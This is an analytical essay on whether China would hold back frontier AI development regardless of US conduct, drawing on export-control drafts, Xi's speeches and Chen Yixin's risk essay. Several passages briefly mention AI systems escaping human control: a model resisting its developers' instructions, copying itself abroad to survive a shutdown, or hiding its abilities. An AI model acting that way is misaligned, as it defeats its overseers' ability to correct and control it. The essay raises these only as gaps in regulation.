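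The evidence on model weights has changed since the summer. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models. They also discussed tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, describes the question as whether foreigners should be allowed to download the weights at all.

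A formal proposal followed on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The announcement covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would restrict the export of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, notes that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both meet the size threshold.

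The export controls may not end Chinese open-weight models, because the exceptions are very broad. The commerce ministry explained in Xinhua that a foreign customer who uses a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface isn't receiving an export. Installing the model on the customer's own computers abroad would count as one. Companies that release a model openly would get a nearly automatic licence, and the controls wouldn't cover technology that is already public.

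| How a restricted model goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign users reach it through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes it as open source | Licence granted almost automatically |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Simplified licensing available |
| A foreign customer installs the full model locally | Export licence needed |

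Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version. They have already imposed one binding duty, which took effect on 16 October. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control. It must name the recipient and the country, and state the technology's purpose and expected price.

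The first results suggest that registration is not a serious obstacle. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing. The account also assured AI companies that they could go on with their commercial plans as usual, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The account has an obvious interest in calming the industry, but a government determined to keep its best models at home is unlikely to have let two of its leading developers through within a week.

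Yuyuan Tantian also quotes two lawyers who took part in the consultations. They say officials kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed. This looks much like 2023, when the CAC changed its rules after industry criticism, although Yuyuan Tantian has reason to stress how well officials listened.

Chinese state media mostly present the proposal as protection for valuable technology. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says that updating the list helps stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" the most advanced Chinese work. The United States has tried something similar. Chan reports that in June the American government asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted. This was not seen as a sign that the United States had given up trying to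 stay ahead.

The draft could still lead to some restraint. Officials could refuse a company a licence, so a future model with dangerous hacking skills might never leave China. But a refusal would only keep the model from foreigners. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the draft's thresholds include 10²⁶ calculations during training, 2 trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten. A government that wanted to slow frontier development could require permission to train a model that large, but the Chinese draft covers only where the technology goes afterwards.

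### From political control to fear of losing control

The Chinese Communist Party insists on directing the press, the courts and private companies, so it ought to dislike AI that nobody can control. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten the Party's rule far more than a chatbot that mentioned Tiananmen. This gives Beijing a reason for caution that doesn't depend on American pressure, and it is probably the best argument linking political control to restraint in frontier development.

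Singer and Sheehan write that AI safety in China largely meant content control before late 2022, but that senior academics and experts close to the government later began to raise catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. In July 2024 a major Party meeting called for a system to supervise AI safety, but months later there was still no clear sign of a government institution to carry this out.

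In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges, and in January 2026 he warned senior officials against letting it spiral out of control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he put openness and development first among four principles for international AI, and risk awareness and controllability second. Webster reports that Xi ended with a call to "improve measures to guard against loss of control". According to Chatham House, he wanted laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to do this.

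It isn't obvious what Xi meant by control. Webster cites Sheehan's view that the word covers more than an AI system going rogue, and notes that Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security. Chatham House goes further and says that human control effectively means control by Party bodies such as the CAC. On that reading, an AI is under control only if it obeys the Party, regardless of how powerful it is or how well it obeys other users, such as the Party's critics.

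The commerce ministry's statements in October show how easily different meanings of "control" can be confused. Its spokesperson said the export proposals would guard against technology running out of control and spreading improperly, and would keep AI under human control. The spokesperson gave the example of software that writes and alters malicious code, which terrorists or other hostile groups might acquire. That is a real danger, but it comes from people misusing a tool, and an export licence would not stop a model from escaping its developers' control inside China.

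There is much less evidence of obligations on frontier developers. Around the time DeepSeek-R1 came out, sixteen companies in China announced voluntary safety commitments similar to those made by companies from around the world at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2026 China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which may help in an emergency but doesn't limit what companies can build. The safety standard does contain tests, but its list of 31 risks doesn't include a model resisting its developers' instructions, copying itself or hiding its abilities.

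Officials could build on their existing ability to review models, collect test results and suspend a service, and their export draft roughly defines a frontier model. It would be fairly easy to add checks for dangerous abilities to the tests for public chatbots. But the largest gap would remain, because those tests don't cover models that developers are still using internally. A model might escape control while its developer was using it to write code, months before anyone filed for a public launch.

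A useful rule would therefore have to apply before internal use, or even during training. It would also need inspectors with different skills. Singer and Sheehan describe CAC teams whose audits focused heavily on whether models gave appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. Someone who can judge answers about Taiwan well may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its capabilities. Nothing in the Interim Measures, the safety standard or the export proposals requires Songhe to check for this before it uses a new model to help develop the next one.

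## Whether Chinese restraint would hold whatever the United States does

Chinese law lets Songhe, the imaginary chatbot company, use a powerful model to build a stronger one. If China holds back at the frontier, it will be because its leaders chose to. Anyone who expects them to do so whatever the United States does needs four premises:

1. China's leaders rank political control above speed.
2. Frontier AI threatens their political control.
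3. Nobody can remove that threat cheaply, so the leaders have to slow frontier development.
4. Nothing the United States does would change their choice.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. The hardest to defend is the one about the United States, and the easiest is the one about ranking, as long as it means only that leaders insist on a minimum of political control.

### What kind of threat AI poses to the Party

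An essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, is some of the best recent evidence that senior officials see AI as a political danger. The essay, published in September 2026, discusses six risks from AI and puts political security first. It warns that hostile use of AI could endanger China's political, institutional and ideological security, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Chen's job is to look for such threats, so the essay may overstate the leadership's fear.

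The essay is mostly about people who use AI against the Party. Chen writes that hostile forces can mass-produce political rumours with deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts. Weakening Chinese models would do little to stop this, because hostile forces could use foreign ones. Chen also counts more than 500 million users of AI products in China by June 2026. Beijing would be unlikely to have let over a third of its population use capable chatbots if it found them intolerable.

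An AI system that escaped human control would be a more serious threat, but Beijing may think it could cope. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report, suggests that the government could pull the plug, cut off the internet and detain the people responsible. This is a reporter's sketch, and it might fail against a system that had copied itself to computers abroad. Still, leaders who expected this response to work would have little reason to slow research in advance.

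Companies have found ways to keep forbidden answers rare without obvious harm to their models' mathematics or programming, and Singer and Sheehan think China is increasingly confident that it can control what its models say. Loss of control may be much harder to prevent, since nobody has a reliable method, but this would restrain China only if its leaders believed it. Chen proposes a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling risks, to keep AI's development "healthy and orderly", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In the essay, Chen also urges China to seize the initiative in AI, and so evidently expects development to continue under supervision.

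### How a fixed ranking can produce a changing pace

Even if China's leaders always put political control first, American conduct could change what they have to do to keep it.

Most of the dangers on Chen's list come at least partly from abroad. Chen cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyberattacks are becoming automated, with AI fighting AI. The list also includes foreign spies who use AI to collect Chinese data, countries that restrict China's access to advanced technology, and the military use of AI, which Chen illustrates with the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. Only the risk of biased algorithms and outdated laws is mainly domestic.

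Putting political control first could give Beijing a reason to move faster. If an American model could find serious flaws in China's government networks faster than Chinese engineers could repair them, leaders who cared only about staying in power would want a Chinese model that found the flaws first. They could speed up work on it without relaxing the political tests on public models, because the public would never use it.

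Someone who expects Chinese restraint could reply that the Party has easier defences. It could disconnect sensitive networks, ban foreign AI products from government offices, or find most of the security flaws with a slightly weaker model. This is a good reply about hacking and espionage, but it is weaker about war, because disconnecting networks would not protect China from an opponent's better targeting. Chen writes that whoever has the better algorithms for sensing, judging and striking will hold the initiative on the battlefield.

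American conduct also affects people in China who argue for caution. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting that the American researcher Samm Sacks attended in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The White House had just said, in the first line of its new AI plan, that the United States was in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were trying to promote safety guardrails. This is only one remark from one meeting, but it is plausible, since people in Washington who advocate a slowdown face the same difficulty.

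### What happened after ChatGPT and the chip controls

The best historical test is the period from October 2022 to July 2023. In October the American government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Chinese caution didn't depend on the United States, these events should have had little effect on how strictly Beijing regulated AI. But the CAC published strict draft rules in April 2023 and softened them by July.

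The chip controls did less damage than Beijing had reason to expect. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and that Nvidia designed new ones to comply with the restrictions. But in late 2022 nobody knew how small the effect would be. If officials acted out of fear of falling behind, they were afraid of a gap they expected to grow.

But China had other reasons to loosen its rules. Singer and Sheehan describe a collapsing property market, with investment down 10 percent, and local governments so deep in debt that many couldn't pay salaries. Foreign investment turned negative in 2023. Protests against Covid restrictions broke out in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. A government in that position might have relaxed its rules for any industry that promised growth, even if OpenAI had never existed.

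The timing gives some support to this domestic explanation, because regulators had started to ease their pressure on technology companies by mid-2022, before either American shock. The Chinese scholars who said that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security were also using a familiar Party phrase, which could refer to a weak economy as easily as to an American lead. But MERICS connected the CAC's retreat directly to competition with the United States, and it is hard to see why language models would have received such urgent attention without ChatGPT. American advances probably contributed to the loosening, but nobody can say how much.

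The case also combines the American lead that ChatGPT demonstrated with chip controls that showed the United States wanted to keep China behind. A voluntary American slowdown would ease Beijing's worry about the lead, but not its worry about being held back. If the chip controls alarmed Beijing more, a slowdown that kept them in place, as Amodei proposes, might change little.

Officials kept the political tests throughout, which supports the view that Beijing puts control first. But expecting restraint in a race means expecting officials to accept slower AI development for the sake of control, and in 2023 they rewrote their own rules to avoid slowing it. This is only one case, and it had many other causes, so we can't be confident that Chinese restraint always weakens when China feels behind. It does count against the idea that American conduct makes no difference.

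### If the United States slowed down

If Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel strong, as Singer and Sheehan theorize, an American slowdown might lead to a Chinese one without any agreement. China would narrow the gap, grow more confident, and impose new controls.

The argument is weakest where it infers less speed from more control. The controls Beijing has added since DeepSeek-R1 don't limit the training of large models, and more controls of that kind wouldn't prevent faster frontier work. If Chinese leaders saw first place within reach, they might also decide they wanted it, especially as the government has promised world leadership in AI by 2030.

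Chinese confidence may already be high enough to test part of this. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. State media have a reason to report good news, and a percentage gap in performance doesn't convert neatly into months of lead. But if China's leaders believe a figure close to this, they should feel confident. They have tightened some controls this year while dismissing calls for a slowdown, so renewed confidence has not yet made them visibly more willing to give up speed.

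An American slowdown could also slow China without any decision in Beijing. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan notes that some Chinese models' performance may come partly from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, because Chinese companies have also published real innovations. But if American companies released better models less often, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. This would limit China mainly while it was behind. Once it caught up, it would have to advance on its own, which might be slower but wouldn't be impossible.

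The table sets out what the two main theories predict.

| | The United States speeds up | The United States slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing puts control first | Keeps the political tests, but speeds up non-public research if American AI seems to endanger the Party | Keeps the political tests, feels less pressure, and may slow research it considers dangerous |
| Beijing adjusts control to keep pace | Loosens costly rules and gives its best developers more help, which makes a race most likely | Tightens some controls as its confidence grows, but may carry on and take the lead |

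Chinese restraint could hold whatever the United States does only if Beijing puts political control first, and even that might not be enough. Beijing might well hold back if the United States slowed down. If the United States sped up, Beijing would hold back only if it didn't see American AI as a threat to its rule, and Chen's essay suggests that at least one minister sees it as one.

The view that Beijing puts control first therefore supports an American slowdown more strongly than it supports expecting China to hold back while the United States speeds up. If Beijing instead adjusts its controls to keep pace, an American slowdown is riskier, because China's leaders could use their new confidence either to regulate or to pull ahead.

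### Whether China is racing now

American companies have been speeding up AI development since 2022, so China's behaviour since then gives some idea of how it responds. In September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that China had not responded by starting its own race. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. When Zhipu and DeepSeek produced models that matched Western ones in 2024, the government put more effort into getting businesses to use AI. There was no sign of a giant state project like the Manhattan Project.

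This is the strongest evidence of Chinese restraint, because if Beijing automatically responded to American acceleration by racing, it should have started by then. In 2026 Transformer still found no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led effort would need. The two articles aren't fully independent, since the Transformer piece draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Outsiders might also miss a secret project, though a large one would be hard to hide in a country so short of chips.

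However, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke give little weight to fear of losing political control, and mostly explain China's behaviour by its economic goals and its advisers' doubts about AGI. Those doubts could fade. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, if only briefly, and by September Chen was describing American models as a serious danger to China's infrastructure. Analysts at CSET agree that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but deny that it has de-emphasised general AI.

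Kyle Chan instead describes Chinese companies as racing to make AI cheaper to run, to get more people to use it, and to build it into cars, phones and robots. Moonshot, for example, trained a reasoning model to work with short, imprecise numbers, which take up less memory. Chan attributes these choices partly to government policy and partly to necessity. Four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and nobody in China can match that. Zhipu, one of the country's best-known developers, had raised only about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

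Chan also reports that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect China's own chip industry. If Beijing's overriding goal were to reach AGI before the United States, it would surely have taken the chips. Beijing gave up some speed to depend less on foreign suppliers, not to keep political control of chatbots.

Any Chinese restraint that comes from scarcity may end when the scarcity does. *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026) reports that the company also plans to train a new model and expand its data centres. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa) describes three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry that are now building large language models from scratch, as if Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash had all decided to take on OpenAI. Methods that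 need less computing power also help a company at the frontier, since it can use what it saves to train a better model.

### Whether China would go ahead alone

In 2023 a commenter told Eva_B that China would go ahead without the Americans, a situation that has never arisen. The commenter cited China's many papers on language models and its 162 places among the world's 500 largest supercomputers, and accused Eva_B of trusting what China said over what it did. Another commenter replied that China had built most of those machines before the chip controls. Both points concern China's ability and don't show what its leaders would do if the Americans stopped.

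The September 2026 calls for a slowdown gave more direct evidence. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Beijing dismissed the calls even as it warned that AI threatened China's political, economic and social stability. Chinese officials can evidently fear AI and still refuse to slow it down, which weakens the case that fear alone would hold them back. The foreign ministry replied with a single phrase about the open and inclusive development of AI for everyone's benefit, which the Russian technology site iXBT interpreted to mean that it saw no reason for a pause. In December the government adviser Gao Wen rejected restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another", according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

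All of these people were responding to a proposal, and one that was rather unattractive to China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate eventually while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Chinese experts quoted by Qi saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. Their reactions are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond if American companies actually slowed down, or if Washington offered to relax its chip controls in return.

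There are some signs that Beijing would consider a joint slowdown. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, said after Xi's visit to the United States in September that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). The two countries' new AI dialogue was due to meet again in November. Ambassadors are expected to sound cooperative, and Xie did not say what the brakes would be. Even if the offer is sincere, it is for joint restraint, so it is no reason to expect China to hold back regardless of what the United States does.

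Some Chinese developers wouldn't want to stop in any case. In October DeepSeek gave away the software it uses to run its models for large numbers of users. Gao Xi, an engineer there, said the aim was to help AGI arrive sooner, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026). Gao described the opponent as time, not other developers, and said nobody would care which company got there first. A developer who thinks this way isn't racing a rival, so has no reason to slow down just because the Americans have. Even if The Wire China article is right that China isn't racing, China could still go ahead alone.

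### "Less likely to race" and "will not race"

China is probably less likely to race than it would be under leaders who cared less about political control. Leaders who insist on supervising AI may hesitate to fund a crash programme whose results they can't predict. Suppose, for illustration, that a leadership without this concern would have a 50 percent chance of racing in the next few years, and that putting control first lowers the chance to 35 percent. Someone who is 60 percent confident that Beijing puts control first should then put the chance of a race at 41 percent. Political caution can therefore make a race less likely without ruling one out.

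The stronger claim, that China will not race whatever the United States does, depends on four premises. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 66 percent sure of all four. The evidence doesn't justify anything close to 90 percent confidence either that frontier AI is the kind of threat that slower Chinese development would remove, or that American conduct makes no difference.

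China's shortage of chips and its advisers' doubts about AGI probably do more than its content controls to make a race unlikely for now. Both could change within a few years, partly because of what the United States does. Washington can allow more or fewer chip sales to China, and a dramatic American breakthrough might persuade the advisers that AGI is close.
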